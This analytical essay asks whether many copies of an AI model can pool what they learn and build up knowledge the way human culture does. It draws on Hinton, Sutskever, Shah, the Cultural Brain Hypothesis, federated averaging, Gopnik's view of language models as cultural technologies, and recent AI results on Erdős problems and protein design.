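Hinton starts from a difference in hardware between brains and digital computers. A brain relies on the quirks of its own cells, so its knowledge dies with it. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes the same problem for analog computers that exploit the quirks of their hardware. Such a machine can pass on its knowledge only if a younger one learns to mimic its outputs, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". In June 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that a list of all the connection strengths in Bartlett's brain would be useless to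 Hinton, whose neurons work slightly differently and have different connections.

A digital network, by contrast, works the same way on many computers. In an interview with Jon Stewart in October 2025, Hinton described a thousand copies of one network reading different parts of the internet. Each copy works out how its weights should change to absorb what it has read. Then all the copies change their weights by the average of those amounts. If there are K copies, and copy k calculates a change of Δₖ to a weight w, every copy ends up with

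w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)/K

Suppose a weight is 2.4 and three copies calculate that it should be 2.5, 2.7 and 2.3. The average change is 0.1, so all three set it to 2.5, and each benefits a little from the data the other two processed. This works because the copies start out identical, so a given weight has the same function in each.

Hinton told Bartlett that a sentence contains perhaps 100 bits (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question). He said two people in conversation are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second, while digital copies transfer trillions. According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said on the Big Technology Podcast in June 2026 that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their weights. At 10 bits a second, two people would need more than 3,000 years of non-stop conversation to exchange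 that much.

Hinton told Bartlett that this makes AIs billions of times better than people at sharing information. The abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which he gave the same month, says millions of times. By his own figures, it is at least a hundred billion. The exact ratio matters little, because all these numbers measure how much data copies can exchange, which is a poor guide to how much they learn. Reading one page of text may slightly change a trillion weights, so copies can exchange a vast amount of data and learn little from it. A short sentence can also teach a great deal to someone who already knows how to use it. An instruction to leach nardoo in water and heat it takes a few seconds to say, and it might have saved the explorers at Cooper's Creek. Hinton's comparison also leaves out writing, which lets one person teach millions.

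A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. People often have skills they can't put into words, which others have to learn by watching and practising. Weights can store such skills, and averaging the weights can spread them without anyone explaining them.

During training, copies of a model already share what they learn by averaging their weights. The University of Bristol abstract gives this as one reason why large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. But most of that training consists of predicting the next word in text, much of which people wrote. The copies stop averaging their weights once a developer releases the model.

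In *Do AI Copies Really Learn and Share Instantly?* (2026), a physicist writing for the South Korean news site OhmyNews argues that Hinton gives the public the wrong impression by comparing digital copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. The physicist objects that today's language models don't learn in real time. This is true of models in use, but Hinton's account is accurate for training.

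The physicist also asks what would happen if one server's conversations called for a higher weight and another's for a lower one. Ordinary training already handles such conflicts by averaging, but if one client wants blunt reports and another wants tactful ones, the two lessons will tend to cancel out unless the records show which client the model was working for. Lessons that the copies have in common survive much better, which helps explain why retraining suits general skills more than local knowledge.

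### Learners released into the economy

Patel's case depends on AIs that learn while they work. He discussed them with Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). Sutskever thinks the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) has misled people into expecting a finished mind that can do every job. He argues that humans could not meet that standard either, since they have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go. He would release something more like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an excellent student who knows very little, and have copies learn to be programmers or doctors through a period of trial and error at work.

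Patel described to Sutskever a single AI that pools what its copies learn in every job. He said it would in effect be a superintelligence, even if no AI had improved its own software, and asked whether Sutskever expected an intelligence explosion. Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely, but that its speed was hard to predict because the world is very large and parts of it move at different speeds. He did not address whether merging what the copies learn would work.

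Sutskever expects AI companies to specialise rather than one company's AI doing everything, because becoming extremely good at something takes a lot of computing power and experience. One company might be best at litigation and others at different kinds of work. Patel objected that the first company to build such a learner could have a copy learn each job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but still expected companies to specialise.

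He estimated that a system that can learn as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away, or between about 2030 and 2045. He believes nobody yet knows how to build one, and that current methods will "peter out" because AI models generalise far worse than people do. He has a commercial reason to hold this view, since he runs a company whose strategy depends on finding a different method.

### How much experience today's fleets gather

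Patel's argument is a forecast about future AIs, since he doubts that today's models learn on the job. The main reason to expect much from retraining today's fleets is the amount of work they do.

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents, copies of a model that work through tasks by themselves, all day and night. That is about the number that Anthropic reported running at once on one internal platform in September 2026. Together they work 720,000 hours a day, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the agents do about 360 working years every day, or roughly 131,000 a year. Google's 200,000 employees do about 200,000. A developer's whole fleet would be much larger than one platform, and an agent may get more done in an hour than a person does. Even so, large companies already gather experience on a similar scale, so most of a fleet's advantage would have to come from merging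 what its agents learn.

The number of hours is also a poor guide to the number of lessons. An employee can use on Tuesday what she learned on Monday, but an agent with fixed weights mostly cannot. In that respect, the 720,000 hours are more like 720,000 people's first hour on the job than 360 years of work. Many of the agents will also be doing similar tasks, and the thousandth record of an agent fixing the same kind of bug will add very little.

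A record is also much more useful for training if it shows whether the work succeeded. Sutskever told Patel that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps and learn nothing until its final result is graded. If each agent's task took eight hours, a day's work by the fleet would produce only 90,000 grades, and the training algorithm would have to infer from each one which steps had helped. He argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours because she can immediately sense how badly she is driving. He expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going and would let a model learn more from the same number of hours.

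Value functions are probably easiest to train where the final result is easy to check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Patel's mega-Sundar would need to learn from a chief executive's decisions, and it may take years to find out whether one of those was right. Even then, it is hard to separate its effects from those of everything else that happened.

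## The view that a fleet is one learner and needs no culture

Patel's case for the automated firm relies on its very large number of AIs. But humans may need a large population only because each person dies after a few decades and has a small brain that takes a lot of energy to run. An AI system without these limits might build up on its own the kind of knowledge that takes humans a whole society. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar argument in 2019 while discussing a model of how human brains evolved.

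### Why humans came to rely on one another

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Chudek and Henrich (2018) try to explain why the brains of human ancestors more than tripled in size over a few million years. They assume that larger brains need more calories, take longer to develop and make birth harder. But larger brains can hold more useful knowledge, such as where to find food, and animals with more of this knowledge live longer or have more offspring. An animal can learn individually or socially, but it has to divide its time and effort between the two, because it can't run its own experiments with a tool while carefully watching another animal.

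The researchers simulated 50 groups, each starting with ten animals, over 200,000 generations. At the start, every animal has a tiny brain with nothing in it and learns only by itself. Each generation then goes through the same life cycle:

1. Birth. Groups that know more can support more members, and animals that know more tend to have more offspring. The young inherit their parent's brain size and its tendency to learn socially, with occasional mutations, but none of its knowledge.
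2. Learning. A young animal copies its parent or learns by itself. It may then get a second chance, either by itself or by copying another adult, preferably a well-informed one. This second stage stands for a long childhood.
3. Migration. One animal in ten moves to another group and takes its knowledge along.
4. Selection. Some animals die before they can reproduce.

The risk of dying in the last stage is

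(b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where b is the size of the animal's brain, a is how much it knows, and λ is how well knowledge pays in its environment. Knowledge can never exceed brain size. An animal with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% chance of dying young. If it fills that brain and λ is 1, the risk falls to about 9%. With a brain of size 100, the risk is 100% if the brain is empty and 37% if it is full. So a larger brain is worth having only if the animal can fill it, and if the extra knowledge brings enough extra offspring to make up for the danger.

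In most runs, the animals went on learning mainly by themselves. Heavy reliance on social learning evolved only under a narrow set of conditions:

- Copying fidelity has to be high. When the animals began as individual learners, it had to be close to perfect. When they began as social learners, about 85% was enough.
- Earlier generations have to be fairly good at individual learning, or there is nothing worth copying. If they are too good at it, copying has little to add.
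- The environment has to reward knowledge well enough to pay for large brains.
- Knowing more should bring an animal only slightly more offspring. If the best-informed animals have most of the young, the population fills up with large-brained individual learners, loses its variation and often dies out.
- Learners need access to several possible teachers who know different amounts, and must be able to pick the better ones.

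The researchers counted a population as having cumulative culture if an average member, learning alone, had less than a 0.1% chance of matching the group's average knowledge. In runs that met this threshold, growing knowledge favoured larger brains, which allowed knowledge to grow further.

The simulation roughly matches some real patterns. Among simulated species that relied on social learning, brain size and group size correlated at 0.72, against 0.42 among the others. In real primates the correlation is between 0.48 and 0.61, and researchers have not found the same link in most other animals. Other theories also predict a link in primates. The conditions may also be less strict than they look, since Muthukrishna and colleagues deliberately gave social learners a handicap in the second learning stage. They also set copying fidelity by hand, although in reality it would evolve too.

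### Shah's reply about AI

An essay posted online in 2019 used this model to argue that AI progress might speed up suddenly. Humans are close relatives of other apes but far more successful, and some forecasters take this as a hint that AI could make a similar jump. The feedback between brains and culture would explain the human jump. The essay suggested that AI might develop in the same order. Developers would first build systems that learn well by themselves, then have them build on one another's results, perhaps by imitation or by transferring what one model has learned to another. Once individual learning passed some threshold, intelligence would rise very quickly.

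Shah found the account of human success fairly convincing, though only one of several plausible ones, and it made him slightly more inclined to expect sudden jumps in AI. But he didn't think the model showed that AI needs social learning. Humans need it, he argued, because the burden of a brain rises faster than its size and because people die. The cost of an AI model rises in proportion to its size, and a model need not age or die, so developers would do better to focus on individual learning.

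The author replied that social learning would be much more useful if hardware was scarce. Shah agreed that an AI could learn from humans this way, but said that this would only bring it to human level. To go further, it would have to discover things that nobody could teach it. Scarce hardware makes every way of learning more expensive by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is cheapest. In a later discussion, Shah added that he does expect AI to need social learning in practice, because it has to absorb what humans already know. His objection therefore applies to new knowledge, which is what a fleet would have to accumulate to go beyond its human teachers.

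Quintin Pope makes a similar point about death in his essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. In other species, he writes, each generation learns a great deal but passes on only its genes before it dies. Human culture preserves part of what each generation learned. A model's weights don't wear out, so a developer can keep training them indefinitely. But further training can overwrite old skills, and a developer may prefer to start a successor from random weights, in which case the old model's experience reaches the new one only through training data. So Shah's argument about death works best for a developer that keeps updating a single set of weights.

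### What 100 discoveries cost

Shah supported his argument about cost with a calculation, shown here for 100 units of knowledge. Each unit takes one unit of individual learning to discover, and a brain's size is the amount of learning it does. If cost is the square of brain size, one brain that discovers everything has size 100 and costs 10,000. If 100 brains each discover one unit and do two units of social learning to pick up the rest, each has size 3 and costs 9, so the population costs 900. If cost is instead proportional to size, the single brain costs 100 and the population costs 300, because the population does the same 100 units of individual learning plus 200 units of social learning.

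This calculation counts the resources needed for learning but not for storing what is learned. A brain of size 3 ends up holding 100 units of knowledge, whereas in the evolutionary model an animal can't know more than its brain can hold. If each of the 100 brains needs to be of size 100 to hold everything, the population uses 1,000,000 units of resources under the squared rule and 10,000 under the proportional one. That is 100 times as much as the single brain uses under either rule, so the difference between human and AI resource use no longer matters.

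| How cost rises with size | One brain that discovers everything | 100 brains, storage free | 100 brains, each storing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Size to the power 1.43 | about 720 | about 480 | about 72,000 |
| Size squared | 10,000 | 900 | 1,000,000 |

The last column is somewhat unfair to the population, which ends up with 100 experts while the single brain is only one. But it shows that social learning doesn't let everybody know everything with a small brain. In the evolutionary model, social learning helps animals use more of their brain's capacity. An animal that typically discovers half of what its brain can hold could nearly fill it by copying a well-informed adult. Heavy social learners in the simulation therefore evolved larger brains, though brains first shrank as the early copiers exploited what others had found out.

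A population can still use fewer resources for storage if its members specialise. A hundred brains of size 3 can hold 100 units together, as long as no member needs to know them all. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that humans divided up knowledge, and later labour, when brains reached the size limit set by childbirth. Under the squared rule, specialists use far fewer resources than one brain that knows everything. Under the proportional rule, specialising saves nothing, so Shah's conclusion still holds for an AI whose resource use is proportional to its size.

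That premise is doubtful for training. The computation needed to process one token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, but larger models usually also train on more tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded, from training more than 400 models, that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training data. That quadruples the computation, the same squared rule as for brains. The older *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model five times as large on twice as much data, so computation rises with size to the power 1.43. In Shah's calculation with storage left out, the population needs less computation whenever the exponent is above about 1.31, as it is in both estimates.

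However, these figures don't show that developers should train populations of small models. Training a hundred models, each with a hundredth of the weights and a hundredth of the data, would take much less computing power in total than training one big model, but this comparison ignores that each would be far less capable. A model's size also doesn't determine how much computing power its training takes. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) cites recent models, such as Llama 3, whose developers used ten times more data than the 2022 rule recommends and got very good results. Its preliminary results suggest that performance depends mostly on total computing power, however the developer divides it between size and data. The computing power needed for training therefore doesn't settle whether AI needs a population.

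### How pooled training turns many copies into one learner

A stronger reason to regard a fleet as one learner is that copies share training updates. Hinton presents averaging as a way for thousands of minds to share what they know. In the simplest case, the averaged copies do exactly what one copy would do with all their data.

Google researchers worked this out for a practical purpose. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train a shared model on data that stayed on people's phones. Suppose copy k has nₖ examples out of a total of n, and Fₖ is its average error on them. The error on all the data together is the weighted average

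f(w) = (n₁/n)F₁(w) + … + (n_K/n)F_K(w)

where w stands for the weights. Training changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which it finds from the gradient, a list of the error's slopes. Since the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, the weighted average of the copies' gradients is the gradient on all the data. It also makes no difference whether the copies average their gradients before taking the step or take one step each and then average their weights.

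For example, suppose one copy calculates from 100 examples that a weight should rise by 0.4, and another calculates from 300 examples that it should rise by 0.2. Averaging the two changes in proportion to the number of examples gives (100 × 0.4 + 300 × 0.2)/400 = 0.25. A single copy that processed all 400 examples in one step would also raise the weight by 0.25. Hinton's plain average would give 0.3, because it matches the single copy's result exactly only when each copy has handled the same amount of data. *Decentralized SGD and Average-direction SAM are Asymptotically Equivalent* (2023) describes the same equivalence for the standard method of training one model on many machines.

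A thousand copies that pool every step therefore end up with the same weights as one copy that reads a thousand times as much per step. They get there sooner, which matters a great deal commercially, but the result is still that of a single learner. The process also differs from success-biased copying. If one copy finds something that would change a weight by 0.5, and the other 999 find nothing that would change it, the weight moves by 0.0005. In Henrich's model, every copy would try to imitate the most successful one. A developer could get a similar effect by giving the record of that finding more influence in training, but then the developer would be making the selection.

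The equivalence is exact only if the copies start with the same weights and average after every step. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, averaging each pair after each network had made 240 updates on its own 600 examples. The average was much worse than either network when the two had started from different random weights, but clearly better than both on the full set of training examples when they had started from the same weights. *FedOBP* (2026) gives a derivation in which several steps by each copy on its own data, followed by averaging, approximate one step on all the data. So copies that learn separately for a short time are still nearly one learner, but nothing guarantees this once they have drifted far apart.

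Today's fleets don't average anything while they work, but retraining a single model on their records makes them even more clearly one learner.

### Copies that stop being identical

An obvious objection is that copies with the same weights still behave differently at work. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, lists three sources of difference. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so two copies can respond differently to the same input. Copies also receive different tasks and messages, and if they have memories, these diverge over time. For example, a copy that has kept notes on a law firm's clients for six months has information that a copy in a hospital lacks.

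But the number of copies is then a poor guide to the size of the population. If N copies vote on the answer to a question, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, Ferreira gives their effective number as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between copies' errors is 0.1, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about ten independent voters, and so are a million. If it is 0.01, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 91. Copies that always make the same errors count as one voter. Adding copies can cancel out random slips but not a misconception they all learned in training. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a single unusual input can make all the agents in a system fail together, because most multi-agent systems use one base model. Their agreement then looks like confirmation.

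The formula is a rough guide to fleets, because copies that do different jobs aren't voting on one question. It also underestimates the accuracy of votes on open questions, where wrong answers scatter and the right one can win without a majority. Ferreira found this in tests with two small models, of 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Letting the copies debate or share a common workspace did not beat simple voting with the same compute. But on tasks that needed more evidence than one copy's memory could hold, how well a copy could relay several facts predicted whether the group would succeed. Such a group stores more than any member can, as a group of human specialists does. Ferreira also suggests that copies could develop lasting specialities from their different memories alone, but this is still a hypothesis.

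Some experiments suggest that groups of AI agents can build up knowledge together without changes to their weights. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented new languages and passed some of them on to newcomers, including weaker models that could not have invented them alone. *GlossoGen* concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture, which is a weaker claim than saying the languages kept improving over generations. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents extended one another's creations into long lines of development, but only when they shared lasting artifacts, were under pressure from their environment and had limited cognitive abilities. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work. The need for limits partly supports Shah, who argued that social learning is useful to learners with limits that AI can avoid. But today's copies still have limits,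 since each can take only so much text into account at once, and this weakens his conclusion for them.

Copies whose weights a developer has fine-tuned for particular clients are more plausibly a population, because the developer can't assume that averaging their different weights will preserve what each copy has learned. A fleet could therefore be one learner in its shared weights and a population in its memories and client-specific versions. How far it works like a society would depend on how much it learns in each of these places, and on whether copies learn from one another's memories or only through the next shared model.

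Even a single learner may benefit from something like culture. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook (2024) used reinforcement learning to train successive generations of agents, each learning partly from its predecessors and partly by itself. These agents outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This is evidence against Shah's view that social learning only adds overhead, though agents in a reinforcement learning experiment may be a poor guide to large language models. If the result carries over, a developer could gain the same benefit by having each new model learn partly from the last and partly by itself, even if all the copies of each model count as one learner.

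## The view that models pass on human culture without adding to it

Patel and Shah disagree about whether AI needs a population, but both expect AI systems to discover things that no human has taught them. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system for this. She and her colleagues see a language model as a means of passing human knowledge from some people to others, like a library or a printing press. If they are right, a fleet has little of its own to accumulate. Even if its developer retrained it every week, each new model would only give people better access to what others had already worked out.

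### Language models as cultural technologies

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, object to the phrase "an AI" because it suggests an individual agent and invites argument about how clever that agent is. They see a language model as a cultural technology, like writing, print and the internet. It extracts patterns from text that millions of people wrote and makes that text easier for others to use. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who later wrote on the subject with Gopnik, defines the term more exactly. Ideas pass between minds only through something external, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, and a cultural technology changes that step, as printing did. Shalizi (2025) therefore describes a language model as "a new form of information retrieval" rather than a mind.

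The argument depends on the difference between imitation and innovation. Imitation passes on knowledge whether or not it is true. Small children imitate a lot, even copying steps in an adult's routine that achieve nothing. Innovation produces new knowledge through contact with the world. A child who suspects that a block makes a machine light up can test this by putting the block on the machine. A language model learns to predict text, and nothing in that process checks whether the text is true. Yiu and colleagues dislike the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements because it implies that the model could tell true from false.

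Yiu and colleagues accept that imitation can include some novelty. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one, and a Wikipedia article contains text that none of its editors could have written alone. They define innovation as going well beyond what people already know. The problem is that a critic can always describe a model's success afterwards as a clever mixture of known things. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell which process produced an answer, so they designed tests in which imitation and innovation would lead to different answers.

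### Drawing a circle without a compass

In one test, each question involved a familiar tool, such as a compass, and three other objects, such as a ruler, a teapot with a round base and a stove. Sometimes the researchers asked which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. Other times they asked which object would help someone draw a circle without a compass, and the right answer was the teapot, because one can trace its base.

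The participants were 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models. The children watched animations and the models received only text, but the researchers report that children also do well with text alone. Each model answered every question six times, once for each order of the three objects, because the order could change its answer.

| | Chose the associated object (ruler) | Chose the object that would work (teapot) |
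|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

On the problems that needed a new use for an object, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored far below the one third expected from guessing, because it kept choosing objects like the ruler. One would expect this from a system that relies on which words tend to appear together.

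Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for discovering new uses for tools. But GPT-4 scored only about nine points below the children, and the standard errors of the two scores were 4.3 and 3.2 points, so the test could barely separate them. Text-davinci-003 had scored 9%, and GPT-4, released less than four months later, scored 76%, which suggests that models were improving quickly at this task. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-4 did better because its training included images or because people had rated its answers.

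The researchers also used a machine that lights up and plays music when somebody puts certain blocks on it. In some versions one right block is enough, and in others it takes a combination. They made up both the machine and the word for the right blocks, "blickets", so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. Four-year-olds played with the machine and worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's observations to several language models, including ChatGPT, and the models failed to infer the rule. In some cases the models cited the team's earlier articles about the machine as the source of their answers, much as a library would point to existing work.

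The models received observations that children had chosen to make, so the test did not measure whether a model can explore. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by acting, also performed poorly, even after training on all the possible rules. The language models' reliance on text therefore can't fully explain their failure. Because all these models date from 2023 or earlier, their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

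### What reinforcement learning changes

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, added a comparison with markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, and a shopper can use it without understanding how the product is made. Such summaries leave things out. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, which contributed to the crisis of 2008. A large model is a similar summary of vast amounts of text and images. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

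The group expects large models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. They don't think more data and computing power will turn these models into intelligent agents. They accept that an artificial system could in principle learn about the world as people do, since human brains manage it, but they consider existing attempts, for example in robotics, very far from doing so. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

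The weakest part of this view is its account of training. In 2023, Yiu and colleagues contrasted language models with reinforcement learning systems, which they said come closer to seeking the truth because they act, see what happens and adjust. But developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, and not only to make answers more pleasing to human raters, the use that Farrell and colleagues discuss. A model that learns from whether its program passed a test is learning from something other than what people wrote. Retraining a fleet on records that include test results would do the same on a larger scale. So the library comparison fits a model trained only on text much better than one that its developer keeps retraining on the results of its work.

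### Models without a culture of their own

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, raised a different doubt in October 2025. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel put a version of Quintin Pope's argument to him. Patel said that humans took tens of thousands of years to build a culture that could accumulate knowledge, but AI developers can skip this step because they can train models on one another's output or on the same text. Karpathy answered "Yes and no," saying that language models "don't really have culture right now" and that this is one of the things holding them back.

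Training gives a model a great deal of human culture, but Karpathy thought models lacked knowledge that they build up for their own purposes. In the simplest case, a model would have a giant scratchpad and edit it as it read things or helped people with their work. Models could also write books for other models. He named self-play as another powerful idea that nobody had yet made work for language models. AlphaGo became very good at the board game Go by playing against itself, and one language model could set harder and harder problems for another.

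Karpathy thought that models were still too immature to create a culture. He compared them to "savant kids", who can pass PhD-level quizzes but otherwise think like schoolchildren. He also suspected that they have too much human knowledge, and that they rely on it and do badly when a task goes beyond what is on the internet. He wanted developers to remove some of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that is good at solving problems.

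Gopnik and Karpathy agree that the models of 2025 were not building up knowledge of their own, but their explanations lead to different predictions. Karpathy's implies that better models with a shared notebook should start to accumulate knowledge, while Gopnik's implies that the notebook will mostly fill with rearranged human knowledge unless something outside the models keeps correcting it. Karpathy was speaking from long experience in AI and daily use of coding agents, and offered no experiment.

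### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test whether models can only pass on what people know, because a model cannot copy the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. However, it can be hard to confirm that a problem is unsolved. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, the model had searched the literature well and found published solutions that were unknown to Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems.

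The claims of 2026 are better founded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that by July AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. It gives the example of Erdős's unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI announced ten more results from a model called Astra, with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. SiliconANGLE pointed out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten had been peer reviewed.

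These results came from an AI company that disclosed little about how it obtained them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore gave several models the same problems and the same budget. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open, looking for important and difficult ones. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

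Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. It disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, once for $47, but solved two other problems in one attempt out of three. It also made 172 attempts on the problems that it never solved. The whole exercise cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone, human or AI. OpenAI released more than 700 proofs that month, which solved many of the problems at once.

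The models Epoch AI tested can't have looked the answers up. Their training data ended in June 2026 at the latest, and all 68 problems were still open in August. The test may understate what they can do, because they had to write their proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model's proof for the unit distance problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. It was that long mainly because the proof relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library.

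This is strong evidence that language models can add to human knowledge, at least in mathematics. The proofs may combine known techniques, but so does most human mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had led to solutions of other important problems. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, says AI models are dramatically changing how people do mathematical research.

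The evidence that models can accumulate such discoveries is weaker. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises the question of whether a model could "lock in" an innovation, as the ratchet effect requires, by recognising and explaining how it improves on earlier solutions. A Lean proof establishes that a result is true, but it may be very hard to learn from. When Epoch AI published Astra's five solutions, it was still waiting for mathematicians to digest them. So far, then, models have relied heavily on human culture to turn their discoveries into something that others can build on.

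A published proof can also reach later models directly, through their training data. Epoch AI treats this as contamination, because a model could then repeat a solution instead of finding one, but one model's discovery would reach its successor in the same way.

Mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI models, because a proof checker can show immediately and reliably whether they have succeeded. People also chose which problems were worth solving. No comparable tool can check a consultant's advice to a client, so success on Erdős problems doesn't show that a fleet could make similar discoveries about ordinary office work.

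### Proteins and enzymes

In biology, a model's ideas can't be checked until a laboratory tests them. Anthropic used Claude to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target molecule, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic reports success with 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the designs bound to their target, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project, and some bound several times more tightly than the best published result. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins.

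The proteins were new, so this was more than retrieval, but the model had plenty of earlier work to draw on. Anthropic chose mostly well-studied targets so that it could compare Claude's designs with human ones. Some of the targets came from design contests. In four of the six contests, Claude had access to the human entries, with limits on how it could use them, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. The project also divided the work roughly as Gopnik's group would expect, with the model proposing designs based on existing knowledge and people testing them in the laboratory.

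In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. But according to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, part of the apparent discovery may have been knowledge that Claude passed from one group of people to another.

Retraining on a fleet's records could make such disputes common, because the records contain both what users told the copies and what the copies worked out for themselves. A model trained on them might appear to have discovered something that a user had told one of the copies.

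### Artificial agents that build on earlier ones

A model's discovery does not show that later agents can build on it. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and an independent colleague argued that existing multi-agent systems had not achieved "compounding innovation", their term for this building on earlier discoveries. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) give a reason close to Shah's in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, arguing that copying alone adds nothing new. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics, could not have predicted its result.

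An agent can produce new data by acting, but in a small world that never changes, it soon settles into a routine and stops learning. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hoped that competition and cooperation among many agents would keep giving each one something new to learn. Researchers have since tested parts of this idea in systems that differ in where they store what the agents learn.

#### Learning by watching

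In the reinforcement learning experiment by Cook and his colleagues, agents learned by watching the previous generation act. In one task, they had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each wrong guess. In another, they had to visit a series of goals in the right order on a grid of 49 squares while seeing only nine squares at a time. In the third, they had to find a short route through a set of cities without knowing where all of them were.

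The researchers tried two ways of storing knowledge. In the short-term version, the weights stayed fixed, and each new agent started with a blank internal memory and had several trials in the same world. It could watch the best agent of the previous generation repeat its own final trial. That agent's visibility fell from 100% in the first trial to 0% in the last, passing through 75%, 50% and 25% when there were five trials. Each new agent therefore had to learn to perform alone, so that the next generation had a good example to watch. In the long-term version, agents stored what they learned in their weights, and every generation started again from random weights.

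On every task, the later generations did better than a lone agent with the same total experience, and their routes between the cities became shorter. The experiment doesn't establish why, but perhaps a lone agent gets stuck in its habits, while a newcomer can copy what works and explore from there.

The long-term version resembles a developer training each new model from scratch, except that knowledge passed through live demonstrations, whereas a developer would use written records. In the short-term version, the researchers picked the agent that the next generation would watch, and they knew every agent's exact score.

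#### Inheriting a sense of what goes together

In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) simulated populations that pass on something more like a model's weights. Each agent starts with six basic items and tries to make new ones by combining up to three at a time. Only certain combinations work, and each new item can become an ingredient in later ones. In each generation an agent makes ten attempts, either exploring by itself or copying a recipe from the most successful agent. It can copy only recipes whose ingredients it already has.

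Some agents also have what psychologists call semantic knowledge, a sense of which things are alike and what they are for. The researchers represented it with a small neural network that learns from successful recipes. If an agent finds that it can combine red paint with a log, the network makes it more likely to try blue paint with a log. When an agent dies, the offspring of a more successful agent replaces it. The offspring inherits its parent's network but not its items, so it has to make or copy those again.

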